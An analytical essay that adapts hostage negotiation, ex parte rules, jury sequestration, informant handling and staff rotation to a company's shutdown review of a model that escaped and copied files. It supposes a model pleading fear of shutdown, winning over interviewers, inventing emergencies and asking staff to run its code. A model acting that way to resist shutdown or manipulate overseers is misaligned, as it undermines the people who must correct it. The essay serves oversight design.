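On 15 April Reno's deputy, Webster Hubbell, spoke at length by telephone with Byron Sage, one of the leaders of the negotiating team, to find out whether the negotiators agreed that it was time to use gas. Hubbell came away convinced that they did, and told Reno that they saw no hope of talking the group out. She approved the plan on 17 April. According to Dennis, neither she nor Hubbell knew of any dissent.

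Stone found it unclear whether the FBI ever told Reno that it had rejected its own experts' advice, or that negotiators believed they could get more people out. Reno later told Congress that she was aware of the pressure tactics and of the conflict between the negotiators and the assault team, according to the WPA Film Library's summary of the hearing. The summary does not show when she learned of them. Her testimony is compatible with Dennis's finding, since she could have known that negotiators objected to loud music in March without knowing what they thought of the gas plan in April.

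Hubbell was right to bypass the chain of command, but of the 25 negotiators who served at Waco, he spoke only to Sage. The U.S. Department of Justice records that in mid-March Sage had agreed with Jamar, the commander, that it was time to increase the pressure, so Sage was probably closer to Jamar's view than some of his colleagues were.

Asking only whether more talking would help was also too narrow. Park Dietz, a psychiatrist advising the FBI, wrote on 17 April that good-faith negotiation would not resolve the siege as things then stood, and that other actions had "repeatedly undermined" the negotiators' strategy. An accurate answer to the narrow question could have left out that the FBI's own conduct was part of the reason.

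### What carries over to a shutdown review

A negotiator talks to change what the hostage-taker does, whereas contact staff talk with a model to find out what it did. Some of the negotiator's techniques could therefore do harm in contact work, where neutral questions are safer. The FBI Law Enforcement Bulletin recommends matching the hostage-taker's vocabulary and playing down what he has done so far. A model trained to please its users might respond to such reassurance by playing down the incident too, and the staff would then be recording the effect of their own technique.

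Delay also works differently with a model, which does not get hungry or tired. A company clearly gains only one of the article's nine benefits, time to gather information. Another listed benefit, growing rapport, is a danger in a review. If the model in the example stays in service while the executives deliberate, every postponement gives it more of the time in service that a shutdown would take away. If the company switches it off, delay costs the company money, and pressure to restore the model grows. The company should therefore run the model only for interviews and tests during the ten days, and decide in advance that it stays out of service if the executives haven't agreed by the end.

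The two contact staff in the example can serve as primary and secondary negotiator. Following the doctrine would require three more people, none of whom talks with the model.

| Police role | Role in the review | Talks with the model | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | The three executives | No | Decide the model's fate |
| Primary negotiator | First interviewer | Yes | Asks the questions |
| Secondary negotiator | Second interviewer | Only as a replacement | Keeps the log, suggests follow-up questions |
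| Negotiating team leader | Contact lead | No | Briefs the executives, tells the interviewers what to hold back |
| Psychologist | Observer | No | Reads transcripts for signs that the model is winning the interviewers over |
| Assault team leader | Engineering lead | No | Keeps the model contained, supplies logs and test results |

The contact lead and the engineering lead should each report directly to the executives. The engineers may have chosen the network settings that let the model out, which would give them a motive to tone down any interview report they passed on. The two leads should also brief the executives together, since after Waco, Dennis recommended regular joint meetings.

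The executives should tell the contact lead before they change anything about the model. If they order engineers to retrain it on the fourth day, interviewers who haven't been told may mistake the effect of the training for a change in the model's story.

Before the vote, an executive should speak to each interviewer separately, without the contact lead present. The executive should ask what the interviewer would do with the model, and whether anything the company did during the review made the model's answers less reliable.

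## Writing the no-contact rule, with courts and juries as models

The executives in the example now have people to question the model and people to brief them, but they still need a written rule about what they may read, hear and answer. Courts and government agencies have such rules because a judge who hears privately from one side may rely on something the other side had no chance to dispute. Two especially useful American texts are the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs formal hearings before federal agencies, and the American Bar Association's *Rule 2.9*, part of a model code that states adapt for their own judges.

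### What the rules forbid

A federal agency may investigate a company, bring the case against it and then decide that case. *Separation of Functions* (1984) distinguishes the limits on contact inside an agency from the ban on private contact with interested outsiders.

The limits inside the agency are called *separation of functions*. Section 554(d) of the *Administrative Procedure Act* bars an employee who investigated or prosecuted a case from helping to decide it or advising on the decision, except as a witness or counsel in public proceedings. The official who hears the evidence may not work under the investigators. That official also may not consult anyone about a disputed fact unless all parties have notice and can take part.

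The section exempts the heads of the agency, who supervise everybody. The three executives are in a similar position, since the engineers who built the model and the staff who question it work for them. A company can't separate its executives from everyone with a stake in the outcome, but it can forbid particular kinds of communication.

Section 557(d), in the Office of the Federal Register's *Administrative Procedure Act*, bars outsiders from communicating privately about the merits of a case with anyone likely to take part in the decision. It also bars those officials from approaching outsiders in this way. The ban starts no later than the announcement of a hearing, and earlier for anyone who knows that one is coming. The National Archives text defines an ex parte communication as one that is off the public record and that the other parties had no reasonable notice of, excluding requests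 for status reports.

Rule 2.9 forbids judges to initiate, permit or consider ex parte communications, or to investigate the facts independently. The American Bar Association's *Comment on Rule 2.9* extends the ban on communications to people outside the case, such as law teachers, and the ban on investigation to electronic sources. The rule's main exceptions have fairly close counterparts in a review of an AI system.

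| What a judge may do | Condition | Counterpart in a review |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss scheduling, administration or an emergency | Nothing on the merits, no advantage to either side, prompt notice to the others | Asking when the interviews will finish |
| Get written advice on the law from a disinterested expert | Advance notice and a chance to object and respond | Advice from an outside researcher with no stake in the model |
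| Consult court staff and other judges | The judge avoids facts outside the record and decides personally | Discussing the file with the other executives |

All these rules ban only private contact. A judge may not take a telephone call from a party but can listen to that party for days in open court, where the opponent can object and cross-examine. The barrier is stricter because the executives never hear the model at all. The closest equivalent to a court hearing would be a recorded session in which the executives question the model while the contact staff and the engineers listen and correct its answers.

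A company that rejects such a session therefore can't cite the courts as justification. It has to argue that having an opponent present would not be enough protection. The persuasion experiments give that argument some support, but less if the company can limit the model to short, slow answers.

### Disclosure after a breach

The usual remedy for a forbidden communication is to disclose it and let the other side reply. Under section 557(d), the official who received it must place on the public record any written message, a memorandum of the substance of any oral one, and all responses. A judge who inadvertently receives a forbidden communication on the substance of a case must promptly tell the parties what it contained and give them a chance to respond. Neither rule automatically removes the official or judge from the case.

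*Judicial Ex Parte Communication Laws and Policies* (2017) describes an example from a federal appeals court that was considering an executive order by President Trump. Many unsolicited emails about the case reached the judges before the court's technical staff could build a filter. The clerk notified all the parties, as the judges' code of conduct required.

In the same year, New York's judicial conduct commission publicly admonished a judge for not disclosing conversations about a defendant. NCSC's *Ex Parte Communications* reports that two sources told him, unasked, that the defendant had violated an order of protection. He repeated the accusation as fact at a pre-trial conference and raised it again when he accepted a plea agreement.

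The rule in the Supreme Court of Ohio's *Amendments to the Ohio Code of Judicial Conduct* (2025) goes further and forbids judges to "receive" ex parte communications, subject to exceptions. A company shouldn't copy that wording, because an executive who breaks the rule merely by opening an email has a reason to hide an email that the company needs to know about.

Disclosure works less well for a review. It depends on an opponent who wants to rebut the message, and a review may have none, so the contact lead and the engineering lead would have to rebut it. A message that swayed one executive might also sway the other two once it was in the file. The Act's treatment of oral communications suggests a solution. The two leads could read the original, while the other two executives receive a plain memorandum of its claims and the replies.

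An agency can also require a party that knowingly broke the ban to show why it should not lose its case. That penalty would be a mistake for an AI model. The model may not know the rule, and an employee who wanted it shut down could forge a message from it. If the model did know the rule and wrote to an executive anyway, the attempt is evidence of how it behaves under restrictions. The engineers should check that the message is genuine and add it to the file.

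### Deciders who did not hear the witnesses

In the 1930s, agencies that sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards challenged the maximum rates that the Secretary of Agriculture had set for them. They alleged that he had signed the order without hearing or reading any evidence, and knew only what his employees had told him in private. An acting secretary had heard the oral argument but did not make the decision. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court held that such an order would be invalid, because "the one who decides must hear".

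The justices used "hear" broadly. An examiner may take the testimony, subordinates may sift and analyse it, and the argument may be in writing, but the official who decides must personally consider and appraise the evidence. Executives would meet this standard if they read the transcripts and logs, but not if they voted based only on a two-page summary.

But they don't have to read every page. Under section 556(d), reproduced by GovInfo, an agency may impose a sanction after considering either the whole record or the parts a party cites, if reliable and substantial evidence supports the sanction. For a file of several hundred pages, a sensible minimum is everything either lead cites.

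The stockyard case then went back to the lower court, where the Secretary and several of his assistants testified about how he had reached his decision. He had read the agencies' briefs and dipped into the testimony. The U.S. Supreme Court still struck down the order in *Morgan v. United States* (1938), because officials who had argued the government's side had privately helped prepare the order's findings, and the livestock agencies had no fair chance to learn the government's claims and answer them. Contact staff who privately drafted a decision for the executives to sign would repeat this fault. Parties to a federal hearing can file objections to a recommended or tentative decision, and the engineering lead should have the same opportunity before the vote.

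When the dispute reached the Supreme Court again in 1941, the justices said that nobody should have questioned the Secretary about his reasoning. Federal law thus requires officials to consider the evidence but makes it difficult to find out whether they did. A company can be stricter by asking each executive to sign a list of the documents they read and to write down their reasons before discussing the case with the others.

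In *United States v. Raddatz* (1980), a defendant charged with illegally receiving a gun claimed that federal agents had promised to have the charge dismissed if he cooperated. The agents denied it. A magistrate, a judicial officer who assists the district judge, heard both sides and believed the agents. The judge read the transcript, listened to the lawyers and agreed with the magistrate, without hearing the witnesses himself.

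The U.S. Supreme Court allowed this by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that the judge kept the final decision and could recall witnesses if he had doubts. It added that a hearing on whether to exclude a confession had less at stake than a trial, and that agency boards generally decide cases without having heard the witnesses. But it warned in a footnote that a judge who rejected a magistrate's view of a witness without seeing the witness would raise "serious questions".

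Justice Stewart replied in dissent that nobody could decide such a dispute afresh without observing the witnesses' demeanour. Research on lie detection counts against his view, since people who read transcripts judge honesty about as well as people who watch the speaker. Justice Powell drew a more useful distinction, and would have required a new hearing when the outcome depended entirely on whom to believe, but not when other evidence supported the magistrate's recommendation.

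Suppose an engineer says he ordered the model to stop, and the model reports that no order arrived. If the network log shows the order, the executives can decide from the file. If the log is missing, they have only two conflicting accounts and should send further questions before deciding which to believe.

The majority's footnote also suggests a safeguard for when the executives disagree with the contact staff. If the staff conclude that the model's account is false and the executives want to accept it, the executives should first order another interview on that point. The company could reasonably skip this step when the executives want to be stricter than the staff, provided that keeping an unsafe model does far more harm than losing a safe one.

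### Why a caseworker's account was not enough

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) is the hardest of these cases to reconcile with a barrier. In New York City, a caseworker who thought that someone no longer qualified for welfare recommended ending the payments. The recipient could send a written statement to the official who reviewed the recommendation, but could not appear before that official. The justices held that recipients must be able to speak directly to the person deciding, for three main reasons:

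- Most recipients lacked the education to make an effective case in writing.
- A written statement can't be adjusted to the points that seem to matter to the decider.
- The caseworker had usually gathered the facts against the recipient, so nobody could safely rely on the caseworker to present the recipient's side.

The first reason doesn't apply to a language model, which writes fluently. The second applies in part, but the executives can reduce the problem by sending follow-up questions. The third applies fully. Contact staff who have spent a week collecting evidence against the model are badly placed to make its case, and staff who have grown fond of it have the opposite problem. The company can fix this by giving somebody else the job of presenting the model's side, without the executives meeting the model.

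The justices also ruled that officials should not review decisions they helped make, although some earlier involvement in the case is acceptable. By that standard, an executive who ordered the emergency stop could probably still vote, but one who had personally approved the faulty network settings should step aside, because blaming the model would help excuse her own mistake.

Justice Black objected in dissent that the government would have to keep paying people it believed were ineligible until it held a hearing. A company avoids the equivalent problem if it keeps the model out of service until the vote.

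None of these cases gives a model a right to a hearing, but they are useful to a company because the rules were partly meant to prevent factual mistakes. In *Raddatz*, Justice Blackmun made accuracy the main test and voted with the majority because a second reader who can correct the first makes errors less likely.

### Juries and the people who guard them

Courts sometimes isolate the people who decide a case. When a judge *sequesters* a jury, the jurors live in a hotel, officers escort them to meals and to court, and the court restricts their visitors, telephone calls and news. Sequestration is now rare, and judges normally send jurors home at night with instructions not to discuss the case or read about it. New York, unusually, required sequestration for deliberating criminal juries, and it dropped the last of that requirement in 2001.

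When a jury is sequestered, the public pays for hotels and guards, and the jurors lose contact with their families and work. In the 1995 murder trial of O. J. Simpson, the jury was sequestered for about nine months, and the judge dismissed ten jurors during that time. When he reassigned three of the deputies who guarded them, 13 jurors protested by coming to court in dark clothes. Isolated people may become strongly attached to whoever looks after them.

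It is hard to tell whether sequestration improves verdicts. Judges mostly reserve it for notorious or dangerous cases, so comparing sequestered juries with others would largely mean comparing different kinds of trial. Sequestration also does nothing about what jurors learned before the trial.

The people who guard a jury can themselves influence it. In *Turner v. Louisiana* (1965), deputy sheriffs looked after the jury during a three-day murder trial, and two of them were also the main prosecution witnesses. The deputies drove the jurors to meals, ate and talked with them, and ran errands for them. The state's highest court upheld the conviction because nobody had shown that the deputies discussed the case with the jurors. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed it because spending so much time with the two witnesses would in itself have led the jurors to trust them.

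In *Parker v. Gladden* (1966), an Oregon bailiff who had charge of a jury for eight days told one juror that the defendant was a "wicked fellow" and guilty. He told another that the Supreme Court would correct any mistaken verdict. Ten jurors testified that they had not heard the remarks, and Oregon law allowed ten votes to convict. The Supreme Court still reversed the conviction, because the defendant was entitled to twelve impartial jurors and a bailiff's opinion carries weight with the jurors in his care.

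Both cases ended in reversal, whereas a judge who receives an improper message usually only has to disclose it. One likely reason is that a judge can disclose a message while the parties can still answer it, but in these two trials the verdict had already been delivered.

The three executives are unlikely to be sequestered in a hotel for ten days. The rule should also cover people around them who could become a channel for influence, including the assistants who print the file, the technicians who maintain the block on their accounts, and the colleagues who eat lunch with them. *Turner* is a reason to keep the interviewers from socialising with the executives during the review, even if they promise not to mention the model. *Parker* suggests that a decision can be unsound even if only one of the three executives has been influenced, because that executive also takes part in the discussion.

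### A model rule

Such a rule can be short. An American wildlife regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Separation of functions and ex parte communications*, covers the separation of staff in two sentences and then applies section 557(d) to the hearing. A company can't refer to a statute this way, so its rule has to be somewhat longer. The following draft would suit the company in the example.

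1. This rule covers the three executives, their named reserves, and anyone who assists or advises them on the vote. It applies to each person from the moment they learn that a review is likely until the company records its decision.
2. "Contact" means any communication between a covered person and the model, in either direction. It includes chat, voice, unsolicited messages, summaries written by the model, and pleas that somebody else relays. Other copies of the model count as the model, including any that an executive uses at work. Material that the contact lead has placed in the file is not contact.
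3. Covered people do not seek, permit or answer contact, and do not run their own tests on the model. The executives send questions to the contact lead in writing, and all three receive the answers. Anyone may ask the staff about the timetable.
4. A review officer with no vote and no responsibility for the model administers this rule. Only the officer may lift the ban, in writing and in advance, for a stated purpose and length of time. Both leads attend any session that follows, and the full transcript goes into the file.
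5. The officer logs every contact, permitted or not, with its time, channel, length and participants.
6. A person who receives forbidden contact stops reading or listening, does not reply, and reports it to the officer the same day. The report includes the original and states how much of it the person took in. Both leads have one day to respond. The other executives receive a neutral summary and the responses, and may see the original after the vote.
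7. The officer replaces an executive who sought contact, concealed it, or cannot set it aside. Accidental contact that the executive reported promptly is not enough by itself. The reserve reads the same material as the other executives, and the person who leaves does not discuss the case with them.
8. If waiting would risk serious harm and no contact staff are available, an executive may communicate with the model. The executive may use what they learn to stop or restrict it, but not to restore or extend its access. Clause 6 then applies.

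The review officer should report to the board, because an employee can't easily replace her own chief executive. The Act, as published at OpenJurist, lets an official step down at any time, and if a party files a sworn complaint of bias in good faith, the agency must settle it on the record. In a review, either lead could make such a complaint to the officer.

The ban on relayed pleas in clause 2 is the hardest part to apply. Before the vote, an executive is supposed to speak to each interviewer privately, and an interviewer who has been persuaded could use that conversation to repeat the model's best arguments. The interviewer should therefore give a recommendation and say how reliable the answers were, but leave the model's arguments to the transcripts. The executive should file a note of the conversation before the vote so that both leads can respond.

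Clause 6 depends on people reporting their own breaches, so the company also needs a way to find unreported ones. Clause 8 deliberately allows only tighter restrictions on the model in an emergency, because a model that wanted to reach an executive could invent one. Some real emergencies might be easier to handle with the model running, for example if it alone knew where it had copied the stolen files. The executive would then have to wait for the review officer to lift the ban and for the contact staff to arrive.

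## Choosing, supervising and rotating the contact staff

The no-contact rule means that only the two interviewers talk with the model. If its answers tend to win people over, they will influence the interviewers, whose reports the executives rely on. A company with this rule therefore also has to protect the interviewers' judgement, or at least notice when it gets worse.

### How capture happens without a bribe

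*Capture* occurs when people who deal closely with a party gradually come to serve its interests or see matters its way. Sympathy is the most obvious cause. An interviewer who spends weeks with a courteous model that describes a fear of shutdown may start to want it to survive. Shared work can have the same effect on someone who feels nothing for the model. After a month of working with the model to reconstruct the network fault, an interviewer may regard the account as partly her own and take challenges to it personally.

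The model may also be her quickest source on what happened inside the other firm's server, which gives her a reason to avoid questions that might make its answers less helpful. If colleagues know her as the person who gets good answers out of this model, she loses some standing when the company retires it.

She can do all of this without lying, by leaving out a doubt, choosing a milder word or holding back a finding until she is certain. The economic model of collusion, in which a supervisor accepts payment to stay silent, does not cover most of these cases because nobody offers a payment.

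### John Connolly and James Bulger

James "Whitey" Bulger was a Boston gang leader and an FBI informant. *Whitey Bulger trial and the FBI* (Clayton, 2013) reports that agent John Connolly handled him from 1975 to 1990. The two men came from the same part of the city. Bulger informed on the Italian Mafia, which the FBI badly wanted to break up, and Connolly's reputation grew with the Mafia cases. Bulger gained too, because the Mafia was his competitor. Retired agents told the Herald-Standard that informants commonly inform to get rid of rivals (*FBI recruited and protected violent informants nationwide for decades*).

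Connolly leaked information that helped Bulger avoid arrest and in 1995 warned him of his indictment so that he could flee. The House Committee on Government Reform's *Everything Secret Degenerates* (2004) reports that Bulger and another informant, Stephen Flemmi, allegedly murdered at least 19 people while they worked for the government. Connolly received a ten-year prison sentence.

This case involved bribery as well as capture. LAist reports that Bulger also corrupted Connolly's boss, John Morris, who later admitted to taking $7,000 from him. But bribes to two agents don't explain why an entire office tolerated such informants. Robert Fitzpatrick, a former assistant director of that office, gave a simpler reason in the Lawrence Journal-World's *FBI agents say violent crimes of informants often unpunished*, saying that what mattered was who had the best information, and that informants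 who were valuable in major Mafia cases "generally would be savable" even if they killed.

An earlier case in Boston shows how this attitude can distort the evidence in a trial. In 1968 Joseph Barboza was the main witness against six men on trial for murder. He had told his FBI handlers that he would not give information that could lead to the execution of Jimmy Flemmi, Stephen's brother. The FBI also had recordings indicating that Barboza and Jimmy Flemmi had planned the killing themselves. Most of the evidence that contradicted Barboza never reached the prosecutors or the defence. The jury convicted all six men, and the committee concluded that four of them had probably not committed the crime. Two of the four died in prison, and the others served more than 30 years. The lead prosecutor later testified that he would never have brought the case if he had seen the FBI's documents.

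The jurors in that trial watched and heard Barboza in person but still reached the wrong verdict, because the people who knew him best had withheld what they knew. Executives who question a model themselves could go wrong in the same way if its regular interviewers withhold what they have learned about it.

Outsiders had little chance to correct the FBI. Jeremiah O'Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, told the House Committee on Government Reform that the FBI's informants were the "holy of holies" and that any attempt to intervene would have started a war. In 1997 an internal inquiry found no evidence that prosecutors had been lenient with Bulger or Stephen Flemmi, but O'Sullivan later testified that they had.

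### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

The case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, is a closer precedent for contact staff. In autumn 2021 he began testing LaMDA, an unreleased language model, for discriminatory and hateful language. The conversations turned to its rights and personhood, and he became convinced that it was a person. In April 2022 he sent Google executives a document titled "Is LaMDA Sentient?". Two executives looked into his claims and rejected them.

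Lemoine then acted on the model's behalf. He said he invited a lawyer to his home because LaMDA had asked for one, and that the lawyer talked with it and agreed to represent it. In June Google put him on paid leave for breaching confidentiality. He took his story to the Washington Post and published a transcript, and Google dismissed him in July.

The transcript shows how an interviewer can shape evidence without meaning to. Lemoine and a colleague assembled it from several sessions and edited their own questions. Early on, he told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. LaMDA agreed, and later described a deep fear of being turned off. When the Post's reporter asked whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine said this was because she had treated it like a machine, and it had given her the answer she wanted.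 He may well have been right, but the same explanation would then apply to the answers LaMDA gave him.

His motive was more likely sympathy, together with beliefs he already held, than ambition. He said he had reached his conclusion as a priest and not as a scientist, and he lost his job over his conduct. Whether or not LaMDA had any experiences, it is a problem for a company when someone assigned to test a model becomes the model's defender. Google found out because he announced it, but a more discreet employee could have kept writing test reports without the company knowing.

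### Whether persuasion spreads from person to person

The case for separation assumes that a model can persuade the person who talks with it without enabling that person to persuade the decision-maker. Lemoine's experience fits this assumption. He failed to convince Google's executives that LaMDA was sentient, and when he made the same claim to a mailing list of about 200 colleagues, nobody replied, according to the Washington Post. But these were specialists judging a model from 2022, so their reaction is weak evidence about less sceptical people or more persuasive models.

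More recent events suggest that a persuaded person can influence a decision without convincing the people who make it. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users had become attached to the old model and protested, some as if they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. Its leaders didn't need to share the users' attachment, because losing customers was reason enough. In February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT despite another campaign, explaining that only about 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Such pressure can therefore reverse a decision, but perhaps only temporarily.

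An interviewer can also pressure the executives, for example by threatening to resign or speak to the press if they vote for shutdown. The contact lead should report the threat to the executives as information about the interviewer, not as evidence that the model is safe. The executives should ask what prompted it, because it might reveal a serious concern that is missing from the file.

Persuasion can also spread as text. In 2025 the blogger Adele Lopez collected posts by people whose chatbots had adopted a mystical persona. Some of them published prompts designed to produce the same persona in other people's chatbots. She collected only public posts, so we can't tell from them how common this is. But the assumption still has a gap, because Alice doesn't have to be persuasive if she can give Bob a prompt that makes his own chatbot persuasive. Interviewers should therefore never paste the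 model's writing into an AI tool that an executive uses.

### When contact staff carry out the model's requests

An interviewer can also become useful to a model without being persuaded of anything, according to *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It about the dangers of superhuman AI. Suppose a very capable AI system may talk only with Alice, and its developers want it to invent new technology. Alice then has to carry out steps she doesn't fully understand, so she in effect becomes the system's arms and legs. If she refuses every step she can't check, the system is safe but useless.

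The page also mentions that Eliezer Yudkowsky, playing an AI in a private chat, once talked a human gatekeeper into letting him out, with $20 at stake. That was only one game between two people, but the main argument doesn't depend on it, because Alice's help is dangerous even if she never changes her mind.

The argument applies less strongly to a shutdown review. The company wants answers from the model, not inventions, so the interviewers can ask questions without acting on its requests. The case of Lemoine's lawyer shows how easily interviewers can start acting on them, since an invitation to talk with someone looks harmless. In the example, less dramatic requests are more likely. The model may ask an interviewer to run a short program that would show how the network fault arose, restore a deleted folder so that it can check its memory, or pass a message to an engineer.

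Some of these requests will be useful, and refusing them all would lose true explanations. It is better for the interviewer to write the request down without acting on it. The engineering lead then decides whether the underlying question is worth answering and, if so, finds another way to answer it. If the model proposes a program, an engineer who has not seen that program can write a new one for the same purpose. This takes longer but keeps the model from choosing the commands that run on the company's machines.

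### The handler and the controller

British law divides the management of an informant between at least two people. Under section 29 of the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000*, an official may authorise the use of an informant only if there will always be one person who deals with the informant day to day, another who oversees how the informant is used, and someone responsible for keeping a record. The government's *Covert human intelligence sources revised code of practice* calls the first person the *handler* and the second the *controller*, who normally supervises the handler as well. The authorising officer must be a third person. Handlers must tell the controller about anything in an informant's circumstances that might affect the informant's conduct or safety, and where appropriate the authorising officer then decides whether to continue.

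In the example, the interviewers are the handlers and the contact lead is their controller. The review officer can authorise the interviews. Under the British code, the handler records what the informant supplies, so a captured handler can leave things out. A company can improve on this by automatically saving every session in a place the interviewers cannot edit.

Supervising a handler is not enough if the supervisor has the same motives. Bulger corrupted both Connolly and his supervisor. Even without bribes, a supervisor whose success depends on the informant has little reason to challenge the handler. The contact lead's pay and promotion should therefore not depend on whether the model returns to service, and the review officer should have access to the raw transcripts.

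Written rules also do little unless somebody makes them easy to follow. In 2005 the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Compliance with the Attorney General's Investigative Guidelines* reported at least one breach of the rules in 87% of the informant files examined. The government had tightened those rules in 2001 after the scandals of the 1990s. Agents had no standard forms or up-to-date guide, and the FBI frequently did not hold supervisors to account. The FBI's undercover operations had a well-run central unit and a shared database, and only 12% of their files showed a breach of the authorisation rules. The two figures cover different kinds of breach, and the inspectors did not choose the files at random, so the comparison is rough.

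Agents and managers also told the inspectors that the paperwork discouraged some agents from registering their informants. A company should expect similar avoidance from interviewers who have to fill in a long form after every session. They may start asking the model quick questions where nobody keeps a transcript.

The contact lead's most useful check is to compare transcripts with reports. If an interviewer reports 34 of the 40 adverse statements or evasions that another reader finds in a month's transcripts, she has left out 15%. One month's figure means little, because she may have had good reasons to omit minor points, but a rise from 5% to 15% over several months would be a reason to replace her. The comparison would also give the company its own estimate of how often contact staff suppress adverse findings, in place of the one in ten assumed in the worked calculation.

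### Whom to choose

There is little direct evidence on who resists capture. The proposal for model-whisperers would screen candidates for psychological stability at the start and again every few months, which seems sensible but untested. Conflicts of interest are easier to check than personality. An interviewer should not have built or trained the model or promised a customer that it would return, and should not have a bonus that depends on its release.

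Before meeting the model, each candidate could also write down whether they think such a system could have feelings, and what they would do with it on the evidence so far. A company shouldn't reject people just because they take the model's possible feelings seriously. The remaining interviewers might dismiss a genuine sign of harm, and they can be biased too. It would do better to pair two people who start with different opinions, then check three months later whether those opinions have changed. If both have become more favourable to the model, the contact lead should find out whether a test result or the conversations changed their minds.

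### What happens when a successor is due

The best evidence for rotation comes from a multinational bank in Argentina. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied 100 loan officers and 1,248 business borrowers there. Each officer recommended how much to lend to a firm and rated its risk every month from 1 (safest) to 5. An officer who downgraded a firm was therefore admitting that her own lending had gone badly. The bank recommended that no officer keep a firm for more than three years.

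During the first two years, officers' ratings became more optimistic and less informative than other banks' ratings. By the end of the second year, firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms rated 1, after allowing for the other banks' ratings. At the end of the third year, when officers expected to hand over their firms, those rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default. Computer-generated ratings based on the firms' accounts showed no such pattern, so changes in the firms themselves are unlikely to explain it.

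A simplified version of the researchers' model shows why a successor matters. Suppose half the officers are skilled. A skilled officer's loans turn out well 80% of the time, and an unskilled officer's 20%. When a loan goes bad, a skilled officer notices 75% of the time and an unskilled one 25%. The bank expects officers to report any trouble they notice, and judges their skill by what it learns.

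| What the bank learns | Chance that the officer is skilled |
|---|---|
| The officer reports trouble | 43% |
| The officer reports nothing, and nobody else looks | 52% |
| The officer reports nothing, and a successor finds trouble | 8% |
| The officer reports nothing, and a successor finds nothing | 62% |

Without a successor, an officer who knows of trouble protects her reputation by keeping quiet, which leaves it at 52%, compared with 43% if she reports the trouble. A successor of unknown skill has an even chance of finding it. If the officer keeps quiet, her reputation will then be 8% if the successor finds the trouble and 62% if not. That averages 35%, so she does better to report it.

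The bank's records support this explanation. An officer who downgraded a firm in the third year later managed about 15% fewer firms, and the damage to the officer's career was two to four times greater if a successor exposed the problem. New officers could report bad news in their first six months without harming their careers. Rotation did not change the reporting of the oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were presumably already settled. The version of the study that Hertzberg and colleagues published in 2010 has the same main finding.

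An interviewer who told the executives in March that the model was candid is like a loan officer who approved a loan. If she finds in June that the model misled her, she can't report it without exposing her own mistake. The comparison is imperfect because a default eventually proves a loan officer wrong, whereas the company will never find out whether a model it shut down was safe. Rotation also had no visible effect at the bank until the handover was near, so a three-year limit might leave two years of unreliable reports.

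Ratings also improved when the bank did not end up replacing the officer, so the expectation of a check was enough. A company can create that expectation without losing an experienced interviewer by having someone else regularly review her transcripts. This is harder for a bank, because much of what a loan officer learns comes from visits and conversations. But reviewing transcripts won't reduce the interviewer's attachment to the model, so it replaces only part of what rotation does.

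### Rotation and reciprocity

Rotation can also break up an exchange of favours. Abbink's *Staff Rotation* (1999, published as an article in 2004) compared fixed pairs with changing ones in a 30-round laboratory game. One player, acting as a firm, could send money to another, acting as an official. The official then chose between a neutral option and one that helped the firm, slightly hurt the official and took money from 16 other participants. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose all their earnings.

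In fixed pairs, firms offered an average of 2.93 units per round and officials chose the harmful option 43.3% of the time. When the computer formed new anonymous pairs every round, the figures fell to 1.65 units and 14.3%. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) found a narrower effect in a game where officials had committed to returning favours. Rotation did not reduce the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer harmful decisions.

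A model can't send money, though it can offer praise, gratitude or an especially helpful answer. More importantly, a model without stored memories can't reward an interviewer for a kindness in an earlier conversation. Rotation can then break only the interviewer's side of the relationship, so Abbink's figures probably overstate the benefit for such a model.

### The cost of starting again

Abbink notes that his experiment ignored the cost of training new staff and the loss of their predecessors' experience. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, examined the drawbacks of rotation with data on individual bank loans. They argue that rotation disciplines staff when information is hard, meaning that a manager can verify it. When information is soft, a manager can't tell whether the old officer or the new one caused a problem, so both have less reason to make an effort.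 An interviewer's impression that a model is evasive about one subject is soft information, but a transcript with the evasive passages marked is much easier to verify and remains available after she leaves.

The evidence on whether rotating auditors helps is mixed. In China, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found more corrections to company accounts in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the successor's first year, much as the loan officers became more candid near a handover. In the United States, where the partner who leads a listed company's audit must step aside after five years, Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021) used the audit regulator's data and found little sign that audit quality fell during a partner's term or rose when a new partner took over.

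Italy has gone further and made companies change their entire audit firm. Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that the quality of the audited accounts was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years. The likely reason is that a new firm starts without the team and papers that a new partner would inherit. This favours replacing interviewers one at a time.

Bank regulators also limit how long an examiner can lead the supervision of one large bank. In the United States, the limit is typically about five years. These limits show that regulators worry about capture, but not that rotation prevents capture or that five years is the right length.

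### A rotation schedule

Suppose the company in the example keeps two permanent contact posts. Each new interviewer spends four weeks reading old transcripts and two weeks sitting in on interviews before her predecessor leaves. Every handover therefore takes six weeks of extra staff time, and the two posts provide 104 staff-weeks a year.

| Length of term | Handovers a year | Extra staff time |
|---|---|---|
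| 6 months | 4 | 23% |
| 12 months | 2 | 12% |
| 3 years | 2 every 3 years | 4% |

Twelve months is a reasonable first choice. At the bank, ratings deteriorated over two years, and a daily interviewer probably has far more contact with a model than a loan officer has with a borrower. If the two terms start six months apart, the colleague who stays always has at least six months' experience. Each handover could then follow these steps:

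1. The company announces the date when the term begins, so that the interviewer always knows when someone will check her work.
2. The successor reads the logs and a random sample of transcripts, but none of the predecessor's reports.
3. She writes her own assessment and lists every adverse statement and evasion she found.
4. The contact lead compares her list with the predecessor's reports and puts the differences in the file.
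5. Only then do the two interviewers meet. During the two weeks of overlap, the predecessor explains which questions work and which technical faults to expect.
6. The predecessor stops talking with the model, but answers factual questions from her successor in writing.

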